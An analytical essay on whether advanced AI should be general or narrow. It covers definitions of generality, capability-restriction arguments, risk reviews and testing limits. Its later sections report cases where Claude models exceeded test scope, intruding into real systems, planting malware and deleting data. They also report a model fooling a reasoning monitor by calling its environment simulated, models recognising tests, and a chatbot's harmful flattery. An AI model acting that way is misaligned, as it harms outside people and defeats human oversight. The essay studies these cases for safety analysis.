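# Should advanced AI be fully general, or is narrow, task-specific capability enough?

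## What separates a general system from a narrow one

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system is competent only within a limited domain or set of tasks, however strong it is there. A general system is competent across a wide range of tasks, including many that nobody specifically built it for. For most of the field's history, the AI that worked was narrow, such as programs that played chess, sorted mail or spotted card fraud. The best-known systems today are general, and some of the companies behind them are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Critics of that aim would rather see developers build systems that are very strong at bounded tasks and lack the abilities those tasks do not need.

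A model that only forecasts storms is a narrow system. It takes in measurements of the air and sea and predicts a storm's path and wind speed, but it has no way to accept a written request for something else, such as a poem. A foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses, is a general system. It writes code, proves theorems and answers medical questions, and its owner may sell the same model to a bank and a hospital.

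### How developers train each kind

General and narrow systems are both usually neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a narrow system, such as a storm model, on data from one domain. They give it records of past weather, compare its forecasts with the weather that followed, and adjust the weights to reduce the error.

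Developers first pretrain a foundation model on an enormous mix of text, code and often images. For text, the model usually learns by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a passage. Predicting the next line of a chemistry paper takes different knowledge from predicting the next line of a program, so the model acquires a good deal of both. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as good answers to medical questions. Training on some tasks may improve performance on others, which researchers call transfer, or harm it, which they call negative transfer.

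Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers do much of this work on foundation models during fine-tuning. A formula for forecast error captures most of what people want from a model that forecasts storms, but nobody has such a formula for a general system that both explains diagnoses and rewrites payroll software.

### Four definitions of generality

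The widest definition is also the most mathematical. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, picture an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Chess fits this scheme, and so, with some ingenuity, does almost any other test. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

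$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 30-bit description for about a billionth. The agent's score, $\Upsilon$, is the sum of all these weighted rewards.

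IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it earns almost all its reward in a single environment, which has a small weight because it is fairly complex. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has paid off after each observation and picks the best one nine times in ten. Their intuition is that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened.

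The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Without it, the sum needs other weights, which could change the ranking of agents. The measure is also hard to use in practice because no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on an estimate and conceded that the definition does not easily yield a usable test.

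*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to a system's priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising, rather than as skill on a single absolute scale. The definition adjusts for these factors because developers can produce skill at any one task by building in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited practice, so high skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence.

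Two of the three allowances have compact formulas. Let $H(s)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $s$, and $H(s|t)$ the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ when it has $t$ to work from. Let $Sol$ be the shortest program that does a task well enough, $IS_0$ the system before training, and $TrainSol$ the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. Then

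$$\text{Priors} = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol|IS_0)}{H(Sol)} \qquad \text{Generalisation difficulty} = \frac{H(Sol|TrainSol)}{H(Sol)}$$

Priors and generalisation difficulty both run from 0 to 1. Priors measure how much of the solution the system had before it started. Generalisation difficulty measures how much of the solution is missing from the simplest rule that fits the training examples. Experience is the information the system receives in training that is both new to it and relevant to the task. Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. Suppose −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both points but fails when −0.1 turns out to be true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right. Being ready for new cases requires a longer program, and a system that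 keeps only what its past required may be badly prepared for anything else.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that sets out "levels of AGI", gives a definition closer to everyday use. It separates performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The two form the axes of a grid. The examples and their ratings come from the paper, and the ratings reflect the state of AI in 2023.

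| Performance level | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Calculator software | Human workers hired online, task by task |
| 1. Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| 2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None listed |
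| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None listed |
| 4. Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None listed |
| 5. Superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero (board games) | None listed; the paper's name for this cell is artificial superintelligence |

A general system's rating is based on its minimum performance over most tasks, so it may perform far better than its rating on some of them. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most", though they expect a very high percentage, probably short of 100. Their grid also has only two columns, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer graded levels of generality for AI agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of actions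 toward a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they object to the grid because it makes generality an either-or property. That objection seems right, because a model that handles all of organic chemistry has a wider range than one that handles a single reaction, yet both are in the narrow column.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a list of abilities and a numerical score, which the grid lacks. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results, and covers ten domains worth up to 10 points each. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 scored 10 in mathematics, 10 in reading and writing, 9 in general knowledge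 and 7 in on-the-spot reasoning. It scored 6 in hearing, 4 each in vision, working memory and retrieval from long-term memory, 3 in speed, and 0 in storing new long-term memories.

That zero shows a weakness in the scoring. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. A system with perfect marks in every domain except memory storage, where it had a zero, would score 90 and still forget its work from one day to the next. Multiplying the domain scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a total of zero, which seems too harsh for a model that could already do so much. A reader therefore learns more from the separate domain scores than from the total.

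### Learning a task and doing it

These definitions differ on two questions, which *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv, 2026) separates. The first is whether an AI must be able to do tasks straight away or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Chollet's definition concerns the ability to learn roughly the tasks humans can do, while Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system can already do them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work", so it concerns doing the important human tasks. Legg and Hutter's definition covers anything a computer could simulate.

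Goldfeder and colleagues reject all of these definitions. They call universal intelligence infeasible, because no system with finite resources can be strong everywhere. They call the human-centred definitions inconsistent, because human ability is not general, and they find OpenAI's impossible to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing. These objections vary in force. Legg and Hutter's sum can rank systems usefully even if none will ever reach a perfect score. The charge of inconsistency holds only if "general" has to mean general without limit. The assessment problem is real and applies to any definition that relies on a checklist.

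Their replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence, which is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how fast it picks up a new skill. They favour specialisation largely because they expect specialists to outperform generalists on a limited budget. Yet a system that could learn to beat people at any human task would be general on the learning axis, even though it would produce specialists. This makes the proposal much closer to AGI than the paper's title suggests.

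### The dispute over whether humans are general

The paper followed a public quarrel in December 2025. LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that the notion is "complete BS", as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. LeCun gave chess as an example, saying "We suck." Searching a tree of possible moves takes speed and memory that brains do not have, and machines have long played better than people. In remarks quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025), LeCun added that people feel general because the only problems they can apprehend are the ones they can think of.

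Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method is best for every problem. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and foundation models both come close to this. He also found it remarkable that humans, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess at all.

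Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if brains do approximate such a machine, which they doubt, people have finite time, memory and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The two sides now agree on most of the facts but measure generality differently, and neither measure is much use for sorting AI systems. A model's ability to learn with unlimited time and memory is a poor guide to what it can do this year on the hardware it has. And if the test is competence over all possible problems, every finite system fails it, including both the foundation model and the storm model.

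Chollet had already taken a more workable position in 2019, arguing that generality is a spectrum and always relative to some scope of tasks. People solve small route-planning puzzles almost perfectly when they look for the shortest path, but do worse than a simple rule of thumb when they look for the longest. They cope well with two dimensions, less well with three and hardly at all with four. Chollet concludes that humans are general "only in a limited sense" and that the tasks relevant to humans are still the only scope anyone can meaningfully measure. Even Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would outscore some learning algorithms on their universal scale. When choosing between kinds of AI, it is useful to compare the range of tasks each can do among those people care about, and the storm model and the foundation model plainly differ greatly in that range.

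### Four ways to be narrow

"Narrow" is also ambiguous. A system can be narrow in what it has learned, in the goal people set for it, in the actions they permit it, or in who may use it and for what purpose. Proposals for narrow AI often don't distinguish between these.

The storm model is narrow in knowledge. It has never learned anything about software, so no instruction can make it produce a working computer virus. Strictly, narrow knowledge is the only one of the four that makes a system narrow in the sense defined at the start.

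A system with a narrow goal can still need very wide knowledge. Morris and colleagues discuss a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI system is given $100,000 and has several months to make $1 million. The goal is a single number, but reaching it could take market research, negotiation, programming and some knowledge of tax law. They also warn that pursuing profit alone may bring its own alignment risks. A task-bounded system has tighter limits: a defined output and caps on time, resources and permitted actions.

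The actions a system is permitted to take are separate from what it knows. A hospital might let a foundation model read scans and draft reports but give it no means of ordering a drug. The model would still know as much about pharmacology, and about unrelated subjects such as poetry, as it did before. Limits on use also leave that knowledge in place. A developer might offer a model's full chemistry skills to vetted laboratories and have it refuse the same questions from everyone else.

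It is easier to lift a restriction on a general model than to give a narrow model a new ability. Whoever controls the hospital's software can quickly connect its model to the pharmacy. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, warns that once developers release a powerful model for anyone to modify, other people can probably remove its built-in safety measures. The storm model, by contrast, would have to be trained in chemistry before it could use any, and anyone willing to do that might as well start from another model.

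### Autonomy and capability are separate properties

Aguirre distinguishes three properties of AI systems: autonomy, or how far a system acts without a human approving each step; generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can handle; and capability, or how well it performs them. People often treat generality and autonomy as one thing because much of the worry about general AI concerns systems that act on their own, but each of the three properties can occur without the other two. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but has little range or capability. A small language model can discuss almost anything, but not very well, and it acts only when prompted. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plays extremely well but can do nothing else.

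Aguirre uses this scheme to argue that developers should stop short of systems that combine all three properties at a high level, and should build "tool AI", which stays under human control. He considers systems with two of the properties more widely useful and riskier, and thinks they call for major efforts to manage them. A reader can accept the three-way distinction and still disagree with Aguirre about which systems developers should avoid building.

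Morris and colleagues make the same separation by rating autonomy on its own scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability "unlocks" the higher levels, but people still decide which level to use, and they may build an AGI and never let it act alone. Not all definitions of AGI make this separation. OpenAI's begins with the phrase "highly autonomous systems". Hendrycks and colleagues leave autonomous action out of their ten domains, although *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes their definition for not stating whether performance in response to prompts is enough. Two people who agree on everything a model can do could therefore still disagree about whether it is AGI.

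Generality and autonomy are still related in practice. An assistant that works unsupervised for a week has to recognise when a task is beyond its abilities, when to ask for help and what its user would have wanted. Morris and colleagues think that the higher levels of autonomy may only work well in systems with such skills, which they count as prerequisites of generality. A self-contained job like bidding in an auction requires these skills far less.

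### Hard cases

AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and Morris and colleagues classify it as superhuman narrow AI. Whether learning three games makes it slightly general depends on whether "AlphaZero" means the training procedure or a trained network. Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system, which produces skill, from a skill program, which is the fixed result. In his terms, the training procedure is an intelligent system that works for several games, and each network it produces is a skill program for one game. But even the procedure depends on exact rules and a clear winner, which most human work lacks, so "narrow" is a fair description of both.

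A self-driving car is highly autonomous but has only one job. Morris and colleagues expect that a car able to drive itself anywhere would rate as exceptional or superhuman narrow AI. A narrow system like this can still be dangerous, because it moves a ton or more of metal among pedestrians. It can also be complex. The car has to cope with fallen mattresses, hand signals from police officers and children chasing balls, which takes considerable breadth within its domain, so how narrow it looks depends on how finely one divides up the tasks.

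Coding assistants are harder to classify because the same product label can cover both narrow and general systems. Morris and colleagues place a code-generating model at the "consultant" level, meaning that it takes on a substantial role but only when a person calls on it. This level describes the model's autonomy, not its breadth. A small model trained only to complete lines of code is narrow, while an assistant that runs on a foundation model and is instructed to stick to programming is a general system with a limit on its use. Programming also draws on other fields. People write software for accounting, genetics and flight control, and an assistant needs to get some of the accounting and genetics right to write that software well. A fair test of breadth would switch off the product's restrictions and give the model tasks outside programming.

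A system that answers any question but takes no action is general, though it lacks autonomy. Aguirre calls such systems passive "oracles" and counts them among the powerful tools that developers could build without crossing the line to AGI. An oracle could do well on most of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains without taking actions such as sending email. Anyone who calls it narrow is referring to the actions it is permitted to take, and should probably say so, because people who can ask it questions can still draw on everything it has learned.

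The last case is a router that passes each request to one of a thousand specialists. Every specialist is narrow, and the router itself may only sort requests. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition of AGI should consider what a system can accomplish and ignore how it works. By that principle, the whole system counts as general if it handles a wide enough range of tasks. Aguirre likewise describes composite systems that are highly general and highly capable even though no component comes near AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models already send each query to specialised subsets of their own parameters. It is doubtful, though, that the system could handle a request that fits none of its specialists. A fixed collection can't extend its own range, so it may do very well on a test of existing skills but fail a test of learning, unless one of the specialists can train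 new ones.

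## The safety case for leaving out unneeded capabilities

People who favour narrow AI usually do so for safety reasons. A model that only forecasts storms cannot break into a bank's computers, so its owner does not need to train it to refuse such requests, watch its output for attempts or vet its users. A general model that writes good software may well be able to break in, so its owner has to do all three and keep doing them. For a weather service, the ability to break into computers is an unwanted capability, meaning one that the task does not need and that could cause harm.

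The harm may come from misuse, when a person turns the system to a bad end, or from loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop the system. The argument for leaving unwanted capabilities out covers both, and it has four premises:

1. Serious harms require particular abilities, such as intrusion into computers, persuasion or long-range planning.
2. Most useful tasks do not require all of these abilities.
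3. Nobody can misuse or misdirect an ability that a system does not have.
4. A bounded system is easier to specify, test and verify than an unbounded one.

If serious harms depend on particular abilities, developers can prevent those harms by leaving the abilities out. If most useful work doesn't require those abilities, leaving them out makes a system only slightly less useful. A system with fewer abilities is also easier to test, which makes the remaining ones safer.

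### Task-directed AGI and systems without models of people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed a related proposal in the mid-2010s called task-directed AGI. He contrasted it with a "sovereign", an AI that acts on its own picture of a good world without waiting for orders. A task-directed AGI carries out orders from people and can finish each one with limited effort and resources, such as making a thousand doses of a vaccine. An order to make people as healthy as possible could never be finished, because more computers, money and influence would always help a little. A capable system would therefore have a reason to acquire them.

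Yudkowsky thought an AI built to carry out the tasks it is given would be easier to align, though still hard. Developers would have to convey what one task involves and which side effects people would object to, which is a smaller job than conveying everything people value. People could inspect a plan before the system carried it out. Developers could also leave out whole areas of knowledge. Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie", for example, would understand materials and machines very well but avoid modelling minds in any detail. It could still do important engineering but would be poorly equipped to manipulate the people running it. Yudkowsky also warned that owners would always be tempted to misuse a system that does whatever they order.

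In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave a different reason for leaving out models of human minds, and asked safety researchers to put more work into AGI designs without them. One of their examples is an AGI that designs a transit system for a new city. Suppose the plans look good to the engineers who check them. If the system has no model of people, the engineers' approval is fairly strong evidence that the plans are good, because the system had no way to aim for that approval. If it does have such a model, the plans may be good or may only be the kind that engineers approve of, and the engineers' own judgement is a poor way to tell which.

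Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that human models are hard to avoid, and foundation models have made this harder, because a model trained on an enormous body of human writing learns a great deal about people whether or not anyone wants it to. Their proposal suits a system that learns from measurements of the atmosphere much better than one that learns from the internet. Task-directed AGI is also limited as a case for narrow AI, because it restricts the system's goals and effort but, apart from variants like the behaviorist genie, may leave the system with knowledge of almost everything.

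### Whether serious harms require particular abilities

For harm that a system does without anyone intending it, a simple product shows where ability comes in:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{attempts} \mid \text{able}) \times P(\text{not stopped} \mid \text{able, attempts})$$

Developers use alignment training to make a model less likely to attempt a catastrophe, and monitoring and other safeguards to make an attempt less likely to succeed. The risk of a given catastrophe also can't be higher than the chance that the model is able to cause it. If that chance is one in a thousand, the risk is at most one in a thousand, however badly the model's training has gone.

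On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues roughly that the company's Claude models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that serious hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put much less weight on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is better evidence about whether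 the safety argument is coherent than about the models themselves. METR also relied partly on limited ability in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered the older Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

So outside reviewers who expected no catastrophe relied mostly on what the models could not do, which supports the premise. But nobody had chosen those limits, and they are shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated catastrophic risk as low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Among the limitations of its misalignment argument, Anthropic lists that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Supporters of narrow AI want developers to set such limits on purpose and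 keep them.

Assessments of biological risk also depend on particular abilities. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts whose skill limits the development of new ones. Which of these levels of danger a model poses depends on what it knows and can explain.

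The abilities behind loss of control are harder to identify. To escape correction, a system would presumably have to recognise an attempt to correct it, plan around the attempt and obtain computers or human help. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) link the threat of extinction to breadth of capability itself. They expect systems with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence that surpasses people in economic, scientific and military abilities.

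Harms short of catastrophe require much less capability. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose extreme flattery of its users may have played a significant role in several suicides. That required only fluent, agreeable conversation, which almost any chatbot needs. The premise is therefore strongest for catastrophes and fairly weak for harms that need only ordinary language.

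### Whether useful tasks can do without them

Many valuable tasks, such as forecasting storms or predicting how proteins fold, don't require dangerous abilities like persuasion or planning a year ahead. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues more broadly that people could get almost everything they want from AI tools short of AGI. On this view, AI can speed up nuclear physics without being a nuclear physicist, because human physicists already exist. Aguirre grants that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

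Programming is the hardest case for leaving out unneeded capabilities, because the useful skill and the harmful one are largely the same. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as the first language model able to find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically. Anthropic wrote at the time that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the ability had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. It added that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws.

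This is roughly what one would expect from human experts. A programmer who repairs a security flaw has to understand how an attacker could use it, or the repair may not stop the attack. A developer who removed all knowledge of such flaws from a model would get one that writes insecure software without recognizing the flaws. Leaving the ability out would then create a new danger for the people who run that software.

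Anthropic's handling of its later models shows how awkward the boundary is to draw. It releases one model in two forms. Mythos 5.1 goes only to vetted users, while Fable 5.1 is on general release with stricter classifiers, programs that screen exchanges for dangerous content. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code at every access level, but admits that its classifiers still block some harmless work "out of an abundance of caution". These false alarms result from allowing some uses of a skill while blocking others.

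Supporters of narrow systems can reply in part that knowing about flaws is not enough for an intrusion, which may also require hours of persistence and a series of actions on other people's machines. A tool that suggests the next few lines of a program can do neither. Abilities can also be limited by subject, and planning within one domain is much less worrying than planning about anything. A logistics system may plan months ahead, but its plans concern lorries and warehouses, and its model does not include an operator who might want to switch it off.

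The reply works less well for the products programmers most want, because an assistant that can finish a day's work alone needs persistence as well as knowledge. The premise holds for many tasks but fails for some important ones. Software is probably the most important exception.

### An absent ability compared with a withheld one

Almost by definition, nobody can misuse an ability a system lacks. This matters when comparing such a system with a general model that has the ability but whose developers try to restrain it, for example by training it to refuse, screening its output or isolating it from the outside world. In 2026 several such barriers were missing or broken at the same time.

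In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems without permission. All four occurred during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of released versions, as is standard in such tests.

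The results varied in severity:

- Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software into a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a real security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode, the model usually carried on, so the stop may have been luck.
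- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It found no coordination between models, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

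The models did damage without having any wider goal, which weakens the case that bounded tasks are enough. Each was pursuing a single, finite objective, much like the orders Yudkowsky had in mind. None of the instructions stated which systems were in scope, so the tasks lacked the limit on permitted actions that a task-bounded system is supposed to have. A narrow goal by itself offers little protection when a system has wide abilities.

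In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise, as was then its normal practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations.

A model with no skill at intrusion would have done none of this, regardless of the network settings or how poorly it reasoned. Barriers around an ability are less dependable, but still useful. Anthropic later tested its defences against the three main incidents and found that the classifiers on one released model, Fable 5, would have blocked all of them. But a monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which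 led the monitor to classify the activity as harmless.

Still, the incidents are weaker evidence for narrow AI than they may seem. They happened in intrusion tests, and a specialist security model, which needs intrusion skills, could have gone wrong in the same way. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. The incidents do support leaving those skills out of systems built for other work.

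It can also be hard to confirm that a model lacks an ability. There is little doubt about this with a storm model, but developers who try to remove a skill from a foundation model have to test whether it is gone, and some removal methods last better than others. A user may also make up for a missing skill by combining systems. For example, a chemistry model's inability to plan is less reassuring once someone connects the model to a general one that can plan.

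### Whether bounded systems are easier to test

A known range of inputs helps a developer use test results to put an upper limit on a system's failure rate. Suppose the developer runs $n$ independent tests and sees no serious failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 3,000 tests without a serious failure, this limit is about one in a thousand.

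The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the situations the system will face in use. For a storm model they largely do, although a changing climate makes the assumption less reliable. For a general model, nobody knows the right mix of tests, because users keep finding new uses for it. Anthropic had regularly tested its models' cyber skills, but never with an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents did.

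Breadth also makes testing harder, because a model that knows a lot about the world may recognise a test. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% figure implies for real settings. A storm model can't recognise a test, so it forecasts the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

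Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Aguirre would require a justified numerical estimate of the probability of failure for any AI that acts autonomously, as engineers already provide in other safety-critical fields. Mathematical proof might supply such estimates for AI too, and Aguirre points out that we can already prove simple properties of quite short programs. Proofs about large neural networks are still a distant goal, and a network built for a narrow task can still be large.

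A bounded domain also doesn't guarantee that tests will find the faults. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the program KataGo plays it at a superhuman level. Yet Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. The opponent played Go poorly but won by provoking serious blunders that ordinary games had not revealed. The $3/n$ estimate fails here because an adversary deliberately picks inputs that testers missed. Narrow systems are easier to test for ordinary use, but they may be no harder to attack. The damage from a successful attack is still easier to foresee, since KataGo can do no worse than lose a game of Go.

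### Narrow systems that are dangerous

Some narrow systems are dangerous because of their intended task. The magazine Transformer argues that an expert with bad intentions needs only a model with powerful biological abilities, not AGI, to develop a new biological weapon, and that many organisations are building such models. The same goes for damaging cyberattacks. Because AI progress has been uneven, the magazine expects the first society-scale risks to come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else".

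A narrow model can still be dangerous if its task requires a capability that can be misused. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had deliberately redirected their company's drug discovery model to propose toxic molecules. The model could predict toxicity because drug designers need to avoid it. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates that met the researchers' threshold, including known chemical warfare agents. The researchers did not make any of them, and doing so would have required other skills and materials.

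Weapons are a simpler example. A drone that can only recognise vehicles and fire at them is lethal even though it has no unneeded capabilities. It may also make an error typical of narrow systems, such as mistaking an ambulance for a truck because its training data contained few ambulances.

A defender of narrow AI can answer that the argument was always about abilities a task does not need. It is a reason to keep knowledge of pathogens out of a payroll assistant, but it is little help with a model whose job is to study pathogens. Making that model safe requires controlling who may use it, or dividing the work more finely, so that a model for designing laundry enzymes learns nothing about viruses. This answer is sound, but it concedes that narrow systems are not necessarily safe. Safety depends on which abilities a system has, and a general model that is weak in biology may be less dangerous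 than a specialist that is strong in it.

Transformer accepts that loss of control does depend on AGI, and it is hard to see how a molecule generator could resist its owners. Replacing general systems with narrow ones would therefore reduce the risk of losing control more than the risk of misuse, so people who worry mainly about runaway AI have more reason to insist on narrowness than people who worry mainly about terrorists.

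### How breadth can make a system safer

Leaving out knowledge can also make a system dangerous. Suppose a hospital asks a system with knowledge only of electricity to cut its power bill. The system might find that a row of vaccine freezers uses a lot of power at night and switch them off. A system that also had knowledge of vaccines would leave them running, and one with some knowledge of hospitals might ask staff before changing anything on a ward. Yudkowsky's task-directed AGI faces the same problem, because it can't avoid side effects that people would object to without some idea of what those are.

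OpenAI reasoned along similar lines in October 2026 when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version emphasizes faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of that. OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style.

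Anthropic had given a fuller account in January, in its constitution for the Claude models. The constitution says Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. They probably do not want the program rewritten in another language, although they would never think to say so. Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from rigid rules. If a model must always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the person, it might learn that protecting itself matters more than meeting the person's needs.

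Both companies sell general models and so benefit from this conclusion, but the reasoning does not depend on that. People's unstated wishes cover so many subjects that a system can hardly respect them without broad knowledge. Both companies also use safeguards beyond the model's understanding. OpenAI keeps firm boundaries and human oversight. Anthropic keeps some firm rules and asks Claude to generally put safety, meaning not undermining human oversight, ahead of its other aims, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

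The 2026 incidents suggest why understanding is not enough. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident piece by piece, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. The model could interpret the evidence correctly but failed to do so during the task. Broad capability did help in one respect. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, and a system that didn't understand authorisation could not have responded to those clues.

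Breadth also raises Kumar and Garrabrant's worry again. To work out what a user really wants, a system needs a model of that user, and the same model could help it predict what the user will believe or approve. Better knowledge of people makes honest mistakes rarer but also makes deception easier. Which effect is larger depends on how well the developers have aligned the system, which METR's reviewers could not confirm.

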